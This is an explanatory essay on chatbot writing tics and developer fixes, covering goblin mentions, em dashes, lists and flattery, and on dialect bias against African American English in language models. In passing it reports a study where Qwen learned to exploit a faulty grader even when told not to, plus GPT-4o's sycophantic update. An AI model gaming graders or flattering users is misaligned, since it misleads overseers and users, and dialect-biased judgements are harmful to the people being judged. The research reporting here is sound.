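Much of the 68.0% in the last row comes from the first stage, which had already produced a rate of 46.4%. The second stage added 21.6 points under other prompts, whereas it produced a rate of only 0.4% when used alone. A model that already mentions goblins in ordinary conversation therefore seems more likely to carry further goblin training over to other prompts. Something similar may have happened as OpenAI trained one GPT-5 model after another, though its models presumably mentioned goblins far less often at the start.

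These experiments trained models to imitate examples that all mentioned goblins, so they don't reproduce OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but to study another behaviour. They trained Qwen on programming problems with a faulty grader that gave full marks to some wrong solutions. After training, Qwen exploited the fault in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. This supports OpenAI's general claim that a behaviour can spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded.

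### Four remedies and a possible fifth

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The earlier figures suggest that if Nerdy users had seen goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the personality didn't change the model's weights, so it couldn't reduce the mentions other users saw.

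OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Such a filter should leave in relevant uses of those words, since a model should still be able to discuss raccoons when a user asks about them. OpenAI doesn't describe how it told relevant uses from the tic.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added the instruction in Codex. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* shows that the instruction came after another style rule, which told the model not to use platitudes of the form "I will do <X>, not <Y>". The Codex instruction doesn't help people who use GPT-5.5 through other software. Gizmodo describes chat logs from Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which a GPT-5.5 agent in another program, OpenClaw, said "goblin" several times in one day.

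OpenAI called the goblins "a delightful or annoying quirk", depending on who you ask. A user called pants2 found them irritating, but Engadget's reporter wanted to keep them. OpenAI let Codex users switch the instruction off.

Zhao and colleagues tested another option, which would let a developer keep a playful personality without changing the default one. They added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

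loss = task loss + KL(f₀ ‖ f)

Here f₀ is the original model, f is the model in training, and KL measures how much their probabilities differ. The calculation uses answers written without a system prompt, so the model can learn the habit under its training prompt but is penalised for changing its default behaviour. For Qwen trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. Llama's results were similar. Nobody has reported trying this on a habit like OpenAI's, which developed over several models before anyone knew which habit to contain.

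### What outsiders found before and after the fix

The habit was hard to detect from outside OpenAI, even for someone looking for it. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Each model was asked what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, ten times without a system prompt and ten times with Codex's. Goblins came up in only two of the 100 answers, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1. When asked for their favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, but GPT-5.5 never did.

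The author took this as evidence against a training artifact and leaned slightly towards thinking that coding personas sometimes triggered the goblins. OpenAI's account suggests that training did cause the habit, and the tests were poorly suited to finding it. The prompts were questions about fantasy or requests for single words, while users had seen goblins as metaphors in explanations of other subjects. The samples were also small. If one answer in 100 contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The post does mention better evidence that the habit was real, from traffic on LMArena, the site where people vote on models' answers.

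There is less evidence on whether the remedies worked. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with versions of GPT-5.6 on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Altman had joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI could have applied its new filters to these models from the start, and a count of creature words in their output would show whether the filters worked. System cards like OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are unlikely to include such a count because they concentrate on risks such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception.

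Wu and colleagues, who reviewed current models up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of tics in any developer's newest releases. In a September note they describe, OpenAI used side-by-side examples to show that it had reduced stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but it gave no overall rate for any tic. The complaints they discuss about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. The lack of complaints about goblins is at most weak evidence that the tic has disappeared, because Wu and colleagues searched for general terms such as "verbal tics" and "slop", not for goblins by name.

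## Why some tics were corrected and others stayed

The table compares the six habits. "Unknown" marks a gap in the published evidence.

| Habit | Who noticed first | Who counted it | Likely cause | What developers did | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" and related words | Readers and researchers | Researchers | Training after the base model, exact stage unknown | Unknown | "Delve" reportedly rare, other favourites remain |
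| Em dashes | Readers and ChatGPT users | Researchers | Disputed; Altman says OpenAI added them because users liked them | OpenAI made custom instructions work better; other steps unknown | Few in GPT-5.4, many in Claude Opus 4.6, unknown in GPT-6 |
| Lists and bold text | Unknown | Researchers and LMArena | Raters and reward models that favour long, formatted answers | Anthropic wrote prompt rules; OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.5 Instant | Rules still in Claude's prompt; current rates unknown |
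| Flattery | Unknown for openers; users for the GPT-4o update | Researchers, for agreement; unknown for openers | Possibly user ratings that served as a reward | Rollback, prompt rules, a promise of launch tests | Unknown |
| "Not X but Y" | Unknown | Researchers | Possibly preference training | OpenAI banned one related form in Codex's prompt | Related forms still frequent in GPT-6 Sol |
| Goblins | Users and an OpenAI researcher | OpenAI | A reward for the Nerdy personality | OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, filtered data and added a prompt rule | Unknown in GPT-6 |

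People noticed all six tics in models that were already in use. A developer that finds a tic in testing and trains it away has little reason to announce it, so these cases probably make correction look slower and harder than it usually is. With only six cases, almost any explanation will also fit some of them. Five explanations seem plausible, and each fails on at least one case.

### Habits that are easy to name and count

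Developers might correct the habits that are easiest to name and count. The goblins fit this explanation. Once OpenAI had a list of creature words, it could count them in ChatGPT's answers, compare the rewards for answers with and without them, and search its training examples for them. A simple search works much less well for "not X but Y" because the pattern can be worded in so many ways.

Lists don't fit. A short program can count markdown almost perfectly. Yet Anthropic has been writing rules against unrequested lists since November 2024.

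A habit can also be easy to count without anyone noticing it. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" have become rarer in arXiv abstracts, which they attribute to the influence of language models. A program can count "is" as easily as "delve", but hardly any reader will notice when a paper has too few of them. Ease of counting therefore helps only developers who are already looking for the habit.

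### Habits that raters like

A habit might survive because raters prefer it when they compare two answers. Lists fit this explanation, since voters on Chatbot Arena favoured longer answers and slightly favoured formatted ones. Many reward models also gave a higher score to the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

Raters' preferences can explain why a habit appears, and why it might return in the next model if the reward hasn't changed, but a developer can overrule its raters. Test users seemed to like GPT-4o's flattering April 2025 update, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Sam Altman also said that users liked em dashes, yet GPT-5.4 uses few of them.

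### Habits that are useful

Developers might leave a habit alone because it is often useful. This could explain why contrasts stayed. Peng and colleagues found that nearly half of the corrective contrasts they examined in models' Mandarin answers were useful, so removing them all would spoil many good sentences. Developers could more easily do without mentions of goblins, which few explanations need.

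GPT-4o-mini used "underscore" far more often than GPT-3.5 did, even though ordinary words such as "stress" and "show" can replace it. A need for clarity therefore doesn't explain why the word stayed.

Em dashes suggest that whether developers correct a habit may depend more on how easily it can be replaced than on how useful it is. Writers have good reasons to use the mark, but a comma, a colon or parentheses can usually take its place, so OpenAI could cut most of GPT-4.1's em dashes without making the answers less informative. By contrast, no other format works as well as numbered steps in instructions for resetting a router.

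### Habits that divide users

If users disagree about a habit, any change will annoy some of them. For example, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after complaints that it was too formal, and other users then complained about the change. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, users could adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use in ChatGPT's settings.

The goblins don't fit this pattern, because OpenAI removed the reward for them even though some people enjoyed them. Only in Codex did it make an allowance for those people, by letting users turn off the instruction against mentioning creatures.

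People who dislike the same habit may still disagree about which cases of it are annoying. The two readers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, for instance, were annoyed by mostly different uses of "rather than". A developer that wanted to train away only the annoying uses would struggle to get consistent examples from its raters.

### Habits with a cheap remedy

Whether a tic was corrected may have depended on how easy it was to fix. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o quickly because it still had the previous version. Changing a system prompt is even easier, but it hasn't been enough to fix the use of lists. Anthropic rewrote its rules on lists several times and still needed one in September 2026.

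An easy fix lets a developer act before it understands the problem, but it may also make finding the cause less urgent. If OpenAI had only added the instruction in Codex, it might have trained its next model with the same reward and examples.

Tics may also be easier to correct when the developer can link them to one change and undo it, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on the two best-documented corrections. OpenAI linked the goblins to a reward for one personality and GPT-4o's flattery to a single update, and it could remove both. Lists and contrasts probably have several sources, including web text, example answers and raters' preferences, and developers want to keep many of these lists and contrasts. Em dashes may also fit this explanation, since Altman said that OpenAI had added more of them. But he didn't explain how, so it is unclear whether they became rarer because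 OpenAI reversed that change.

### Whether word counts moved developers

In most of these cases, complaints came before systematic counts. Altman called ChatGPT's em dashes annoying in July 2025, and the counts by Freeburg and Czuma appeared in 2026. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only after users had complained about an overfamiliar tone.

"Delve" comes closest to being an exception. Researchers and other readers posted about it within days of one another, and OpenAI had evidently noticed the discussion by early April 2024. It is not known whether OpenAI then changed anything.

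Timing alone can't show that a complaint or a study caused a correction. A conspicuous habit may lead readers to complain, researchers to count how often it appears and developers to correct it, all independently. Training also takes time, so a model released soon after a complaint may have learned its style before anyone complained.

Freeburg makes a stronger claim about em dashes, that "once named, the artifact becomes straightforward to tune". The evidence is the drop in their use between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 also wrote no headings, bullet points or bold text under the plain prompt, while GPT-4.1 wrote plenty. OpenAI may have moved the model towards plainer prose in general, which may have reduced em dashes too. If publicity contributed, it came from users rather than from Freeburg's paper, because GPT-5.4 already had its low rate when Freeburg tested it.

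There is slightly better evidence that publicity changed what authors did. Geng and Trotta list citation counts for the papers that first linked certain words to ChatGPT. Two papers that highlighted words such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "meticulous" had 87 and 58 citations. Geng and Trotta's own earlier paper, which highlighted "significant" and "additionally", had 11. The words from the more-cited papers began to decline in April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally" kept rising.

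Geng and Trotta recognize that the comparison has a weakness, because few authors would delete a word as common as "significant" even if they had read the paper.

### OpenAI's rules for style

OpenAI's Model Spec contains its general rules for style. The company says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people "tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The rules only partly settle which stylistic tics are bugs.

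Every rule has a level of authority. Root and system rules are fixed, so neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override them. Most of them concern serious harm, illegal behaviour or attempts to get around the order of authority. The rules on sycophancy, tone and layout are defaults, and these come in two strengths:

- A user-level default applies unless someone explicitly asks for something else.
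- A guideline can also give way to hints, such as the subject or the user's own tone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) makes "Don't be sycophantic" a user-level default, while "Be clear and direct", "Be warm" and "Be suitably professional" are guidelines. If a user writes "yooooooooo", the model may answer "Yo! What's up?" because the greeting implies a casual tone. But if a user mentions that a definition seems "kind of bad", the model should assess its accuracy as it would for anyone else.

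OpenAI explains that people need truthfulness and objectivity to be predictable, so these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". When a user explicitly asks for a change, they know about it. So even the rule against sycophancy can be changed, and a user who wanted only praise for a poem could presumably ask for it.

OpenAI wants the model to use bold text, italics and bullet points to help readers scan an answer, and to answer a question directly before giving any background. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France, the model can answer "Paris is the capital of France", but it shouldn't give a short description of French culture that eventually mentions Paris. Under the same guideline, the model should avoid purple prose, hyperbole and clichés that don't make the answer clearer.

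### What the rules leave out

OpenAI's rule against sycophancy allows any amount of praise as long as the user also gets the criticism. OpenAI gives two sample responses to a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The haiku doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Both responses praise it. The acceptable one is longer and in places more effusive, calling the poem "a unique and evocative moment", but it also suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllables. The unacceptable one doesn't mention the syllables.

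OpenAI has a separate guideline against unprompted personal comments, which covers compliments about the user. One of its examples of a violation is a weather report that calls the day perfect for someone with the user's sense of style. This kind of flattery therefore breaks a weaker rule than changing a factual answer to agree with the user does.

Most of the tics would be acceptable under OpenAI's guidance. Two of the answers it presents as acceptable begin by calling the user's question good, and many contain em dashes. The guidance itself uses a corrective contrast: "curiosity isn't just about solving problems: it's about pushing the boundaries". OpenAI does object to one answer that calls a method of encryption an "intricate mathematical dance", but its objection is that the phrasing is romanticized and performative, so the word "intricate" would be acceptable elsewhere.

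The rules also apply to one answer at a time, whereas overuse can only be seen across many answers. In "Be warm", OpenAI asks for playfulness and "a spark of the unexpected", and a single mention of a goblin arguably provides both. By the fiftieth mention, goblins are no longer unexpected, but each answer may still look fine on its own. A rule against overuse would need to set a frequency, such as no more than one mention in 10,000 answers. A model can't deliberately follow such a rule, because it doesn't see the answers it gives to other users. Developers therefore have to control the frequency through training or ban the word except where the subject calls for it.

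Anthropic's published prompts for Claude also set layout defaults that users can change, and give reasons based on clarity and tone. They differ in naming particular words to avoid, such as "genuinely". This makes violations easy to find, but the list will need updating whenever the model starts overusing another word.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of the changes list new guidance for conversations with teenagers, a clarification about false premises, a section on capabilities and limits, and smaller edits. They mention no new rule about praise, lists or particular words.

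### From a rule to a test

Writing down a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Before GPT-4.5 came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had contrasted a "firm sounding board" with a "sponge that doles out praise." The Decoder described this wording as a response to criticism that models were too agreeable. OpenAI still released the flattering GPT-4o update later, in April 2025.

OpenAI says its models and its rules can differ because training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, no training can cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. It treats accidental training against the rules as a serious bug, but says it may change either the model or the rule to resolve the conflict. The rules usually describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of current models, so they partly describe what OpenAI already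 does and are a less independent standard than a reader might expect.

OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement in newer models, though a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI says it also has more specific assessments of sycophancy and of "personality and style", but in that account it gives no results for them and doesn't explain whether the style assessment counts words, lists or sentence patterns.

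Outsiders can run some tests of their own. With *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI placed an earlier version of the Model Spec in the public domain and released its evaluation prompts. *SpecEval* (2025) audits models against their own developers' rules. In its main analysis, each model judges its own answers, which is a weakness for testing style because a model may rate its own habits too favorably. *SpecEval* also compares judges from different developers, which could reveal some of this bias.

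### Why small tests miss rare words

A small test can detect sycophancy much more easily than a rare word. To compare two versions of a model, a developer needs roughly this many answers from each:

n ≈ 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that show the behaviour in the old and new versions. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

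Suppose an update raises the share of false claims that a model endorses from 10% to 20%. The developer needs about 200 answers from each version. Now suppose "goblin" appears in one answer in 10,000 and becomes 175% more common, which was the increase OpenAI found after GPT-5.1. The developer would need about 96,000 answers from each version. (The starting rate is invented.)

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI can easily collect 96,000 answers after a launch. Knowing which word to count is harder. A developer could compare the frequency of every word in two versions of a model, much as *Antislop* compares models with human text. But many words would change in frequency because users had started asking about different subjects, and the developer would have to separate those from the tics.

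Developers can respond quickly when a problem appears in a metric they already track. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. By contrast, OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins in November 2025, after complaints, and didn't retire the Nerdy personality until March 2026.

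Flagged content is probably more urgent than a mention of goblins, so monitoring isn't the only reason for the difference in speed. But GPT-4o's sycophancy was urgent too, and OpenAI learned about it from users because no launch test measured it. After the goblin investigation, OpenAI said its researchers had new tools for auditing models' behaviour, but didn't say whether they would use them before every release.

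### Three outcomes that people call a fix

When a developer or journalist says a tic has been fixed, the model may produce it less often by default, users may now be able to switch it off, or an instruction may be suppressing a tendency the model still has.

Freeburg tested models' use of em dashes with and without an explicit ban, which separates the first two outcomes. GPT-5.4 used few em dashes even without the ban, so its default had changed. Claude Opus 4.6 used many by default but none under the ban, so users could turn the habit off. GPT-4.1 fit neither outcome because it still used many under the ban. In November 2025, OpenAI promised that users could turn the habit off, although the Digital Trends headline, "ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit", could suggest that the default had changed.

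The goblin instruction in Codex hides a tic. OpenAI published a command that starts GPT-5.5 without the instruction, so anyone with access to that version of Codex could check whether the creatures came back. The same test would work for Anthropic's list rules, by comparing Claude's app with the same model on Anthropic's API. If the lists return without the app's prompt, then the prompt was suppressing them.

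Some changes are harder to classify. OpenAI described its January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant, which made ChatGPT more conversational by default, as an update to the personality's system prompt, so the model itself may not have changed. OpenAI's February and May changes also applied to its programming interface, which doesn't use ChatGPT's system prompt, so they probably involved new versions of the models. The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses" and is OpenAI's clearest announced attempt to make lists less common by default. OpenAI gave no figures for the result.

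A habit can also become rarer in a product when the developer removes a model that has it. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT but kept it available to other developers. GPT-4.1 had used more em dashes than any other model in Freeburg's test. Its removal would have slightly reduced the number of em dashes in ChatGPT's answers, even though OpenAI hadn't corrected the model itself.

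## Whether annoyance separates quirks from biases

Developers corrected several tics after users complained, which suggests a simple rule: correct a behaviour when enough users notice it and dislike it. The rule depends on three probabilities:

share of users annoyed = P(encounter) · P(notice | encounter) · P(dislike | notice)

The developer acts when this share passes a threshold. Suppose that 90% of users encounter em dashes, 40% of those notice them, and 30% of those who notice dislike them. Em dashes would then annoy about 11% of users, and a developer with a threshold of 5% would correct them. (These numbers are invented.)

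The rule takes little effort to apply, because users complain without being asked, including about things nobody thought to test. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured GPT-4o's flattery, and no evaluation score revealed the goblins. The rule also reflects real use, since a daily user can get tired of a phrase in a way that a tester who reads ten answers can't.

The best argument for using annoyance as the test is that style has no standard apart from its readers. No fact makes three em dashes per 1,000 words correct and ten incorrect, whereas a date can be wrong even if every reader likes it. A developer deciding whether ten is too many has little to go by except whether most readers think so.

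### Harmless habits and invisible harms

People who judge habits by how annoying they are can end up calling harmless ones defects. GPT-4.1 used a lot of em dashes in Freeburg's test, but one of the human essayists used them at an even higher rate. It is hard to explain why the model's rate would be a defect when the essayist's is not.

Some of the annoyance may come from the belief that a machine wrote the text. The Reddit user who objected to Bryan Vance's dashes, for example, was complaining about punctuation written by a person. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same passage labeled as the work of either a human or a chatbot. If the chatbot label alone made readers more annoyed, changing the punctuation would not address their real objection.

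The rule also misses biases. Users may like a bias, as participants in the sycophancy experiments liked advice that took their side. They may also have no chance to notice one, because unequal treatment becomes visible only when someone compares answers about different people, and most users see only their own conversations. The person harmed may not be a user at all. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, a rejected applicant never sees the model's answer.

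Suppose a bias affects 5% of users, 1% of those users notice it, and everyone who notices objects. It would annoy one user in 2,000. Even if every affected user noticed, they would number less than half of the people annoyed by em dashes in the earlier example. The rule is based on how many people are annoyed and ignores how badly each of them is treated.

### Prejudice against African American English

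African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. For example, its speakers may use "be" for something that happens regularly, or leave out "is" and "are".

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that linguists use to study prejudice in people. In the original method, listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. The researchers instead gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

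They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Because the two versions had the same meaning, a consistent difference had to come from the dialect. People who speak different dialects often write about different subjects, so the researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets and got similar results.

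"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In studies from 1933 and 1951, the same three were among the top five adjectives Americans chose to describe African Americans.

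The models also matched speakers with jobs. They associated African American English least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of this association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

In a set of hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. A defendant's dialect shouldn't affect the verdict at all. No court decides cases this way, though, and the effect might be smaller with a real case file, which would give a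 model much more to consider.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling and grammar alone could account for the results, using texts in other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts to which they had added errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against nonstandard text could adequately explain the results.

### What human feedback changed

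Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, to GPT-3.5, which was trained using human feedback. They tested each model with the tweets and also asked it directly about African Americans. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
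| Open questions about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judgements based on dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 gave significantly more favourable associations than GPT-3, but its associations based on dialect hardly changed. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. But whatever OpenAI did to improve the model's open statements about African Americans didn't have the same effect on its judgements of their dialect. Similarly, larger models were better at processing African American English and less openly prejudiced, but more prejudiced against the dialect.

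Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because people recognize open racism but know less about covert racism. Developers therefore remove open racism by filtering data and training on feedback, while common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Kalluri, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), compared the companies' efforts to whack-a-mole because they had improved only on the problems that critics had raised. If that is right, developers had in effect followed the annoyance rule and, as one would expect, missed a bias that critics had not raised.

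### Tests on newer models

The prejudice persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about 15 short introductions and 20 messages. Each text had two versions with the same content, one in each dialect. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

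| Question | Average change, percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text have a professional tone? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

Calling someone less hireable for the same content is more worrying than the largest difference, which is on the first question. Many employers treat standard English as part of a professional tone, so a model that answers "no" to that question may be describing a convention, while a judgment about hireability is closer to a decision about the person. The sizes of the differences are uncertain, because Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and constructed them by applying a list of dialect features systematically. Real speakers may use fewer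 of these features at once.

Törnberg ran another experiment that changed only the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Studies of human employers have found the opposite. Törnberg suggests that training may have corrected, and even overcorrected, the bias that auditors can most easily check, without correcting the prejudice against dialect. The study didn't examine how developers trained the models, so this is an inference. But a developer who tested only names could easily conclude that its model had no racial bias in hiring.

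Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They generally gave the versions in African American English lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones, and the differences were mostly larger when the models rated both versions together. Side-by-side comparison increased the standardized differences by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, but didn't consistently increase them for other versions of Llama. Employers who ask a model to rank applicants are also asking it to compare them side by side.

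Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialects often made the bias worse in these comparisons. They say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more favourable when race was mentioned openly. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, not about tweets labelled by dialect. Both results could be correct if training taught models to speak well of the group but not of its dialect.

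The problem also extends beyond the United States. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German. All the models it tested were biased against dialect speakers in the adjectives they chose and in their decisions, which a prejudice specific to race can't fully explain. Naming the dialect increased the bias.

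The evidence in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) is weaker. The study tested how ten open models described people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, based on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. The models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin more strongly with negative adjectives than standard American English. The effects were small and only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji got from a meaningless comparison between someone who likes red and someone who likes blue. For Pidgin speakers, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which doesn't fit any coherent stereotype. The results may partly reflect the models' difficulty processing the text. The study also measured only word probabilities, not decisions.

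### Whose annoyance counts

The annoyance rule has to specify whose annoyance counts. Raters have the most direct influence because developers train reward models on their choices. But raters may not represent the people who use the finished product, and the reward models could learn the raters' prejudices as well as their tastes.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for prejudice against African American English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to convert the prompts and answers into that dialect. The models then picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 scored the standard versions higher on average.

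The results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the prejudice in the main test may therefore have been a reaction to awkward conversion. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated one conversion tool's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the test on human-written texts was also flawed, because the reward models scored the texts without any prompt.

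Paying users have a different kind of influence, because developers lose money when those users leave. After the backlash over GPT-5, OpenAI restored access to its earlier models within days. Job applicants judged by an employer's chatbot don't have this influence, because they aren't the ones paying for it.

A third group is people whose own English resembles the tic. Readers who treat em dashes or "delve" as signs of a chatbot will sometimes misjudge people who have always written that way. The theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English has little support, but readers who believe it may still become suspicious of Nigerian writers. The models in Abdullah and Orji's study didn't seem to be biased in this way. Overall, they linked Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. But a language model had written the Nigerian sentences, and the ten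 models predicted them more easily than sentences in the other three varieties, so they may just have favoured familiar wording.

Juzek and Ward argue that whether overuse is a failure, and whether developers should correct it, depends on whose preferences a model ought to reflect, so counting words can't settle these disagreements. They point out that workers in the Global South now influence the language of a technology used worldwide, whereas changes in language have mostly spread from the Global North. If developers removed "delve" because readers in the Global North disliked it, they would override that influence. Yet these workers have little power, since their jobs are precarious and often badly paid.

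Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should intervene. If they do, they could recruit a wider range of raters or rebalance the preference data afterwards. Recruiting more widely may not be enough, because an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. If nine in ten raters chose a style 55% of the time, and the remaining tenth disliked it and chose it only 20% of the time, the style would still win 51.5% of comparisons, so training would favour it.

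### Effects that no single user notices

If a chatbot rewrites a million cover letters in one style, each applicant may be pleased with the result. Only someone who reads hundreds of the letters will notice how similar they have become. Complaints from applicants would not reveal the similarity, because nothing is wrong with any one letter.

Words that language models use unusually often have spread through scientific papers. A 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which Juzek and Ward cite, found that language models have also influenced speech.

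The spread of a few words doesn't prove that people are writing or speaking more alike, since people can pick up a new word without dropping any old ones. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much writers differed from one another before and after they began using chatbots. Juzek and Ward also suggest that the shift may be ordinary language change between generations, only faster. If so, it is less obviously harmful, though speed could still matter if a few companies' training decisions determine which words spread.

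Dialects may be at greater risk than vocabulary. Abdullah and Orji describe research by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 overwhelmingly answered in standard American English, whichever of ten varieties of English the user wrote in. Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the prompt is in African American English. This could make dialects rarer in writing over time, although neither study measured this.

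It isn't obvious what a model should do instead. Some speakers might welcome an answer in their own dialect, while others might find the imitation insulting. Mire and colleagues recommend working with the dialect's speakers to decide.

Annoyance can slow convergence if a word is conspicuous enough. Authors began to drop "delve" once it became notorious, but they kept using "significant". Words that irritate nobody are therefore the most likely to keep spreading.

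### A difference of degree or of kind

If biases are just severe quirks, annoyance might serve as an early warning, and developers could treat every tic as a mild bias. But if quirks and biases are different kinds of problem, developers could measure annoyance precisely and still miss the harm that biases do.

Quirks and biases can share causes, which supports the idea that they differ in degree. Two of the reward models that favoured lists and bold text in Zhang and colleagues' study, FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM, also preferred standard English in both of Mire and colleagues' tests. The goblins and the GPT-4o flattery both seem to have come from rewards meant to improve the model's personality or usefulness.

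The shift from tone to judgement is also gradual, so it is hard to identify exactly where politeness becomes bad advice. "Great question!" is a pleasantry, but "Great question, you clearly understand the subject" makes a claim about the user, and "Great plan!" may persuade the user to go ahead.

The opposing argument is that a bias changes what a model asserts or whom it treats worse, even if it happens only once. An applicant whom a model rejects for dialect has suffered an injustice, however rarely this happens. On this view, a shared cause proves little, because the same reward can encourage both clear headings and false confidence, and only the false confidence misleads anyone. Intermediate cases show that the boundary is blurred, but the cases at either end can still be quite different.

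Flattering openers are a useful test because they can become less annoying and more misleading as they become rarer. A model that begins every answer with "Great question!" will irritate people, but they will soon learn to ignore the phrase. If a model uses the phrase only occasionally, it annoys few people and is more likely to be believed, so it does more harm when the praise is undeserved.

The same phrase could also become a bias if a model used it more often with some groups of people than with others. A model that praised questions in standard English more often than the same questions in African American English would be treating people unequally, even if each "Great question!" looked harmless. Nobody could detect this from a single conversation.

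OpenAI observes that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and that the habit became hard to miss as the goblins multiplied. The repetition made the habit more annoying but not more harmful in any other way. If every answer mentioned a goblin, the model would be tiresome, but the goblins wouldn't make it state anything false or treat anyone worse than anyone else.

The word "goblin" can do some harm if it replaces information. A user who reads that a situation could turn into "legal goblins" still doesn't know which law might cause trouble. This is as true of the first use as of the fiftieth, so the problem is the missing information rather than the repetition.

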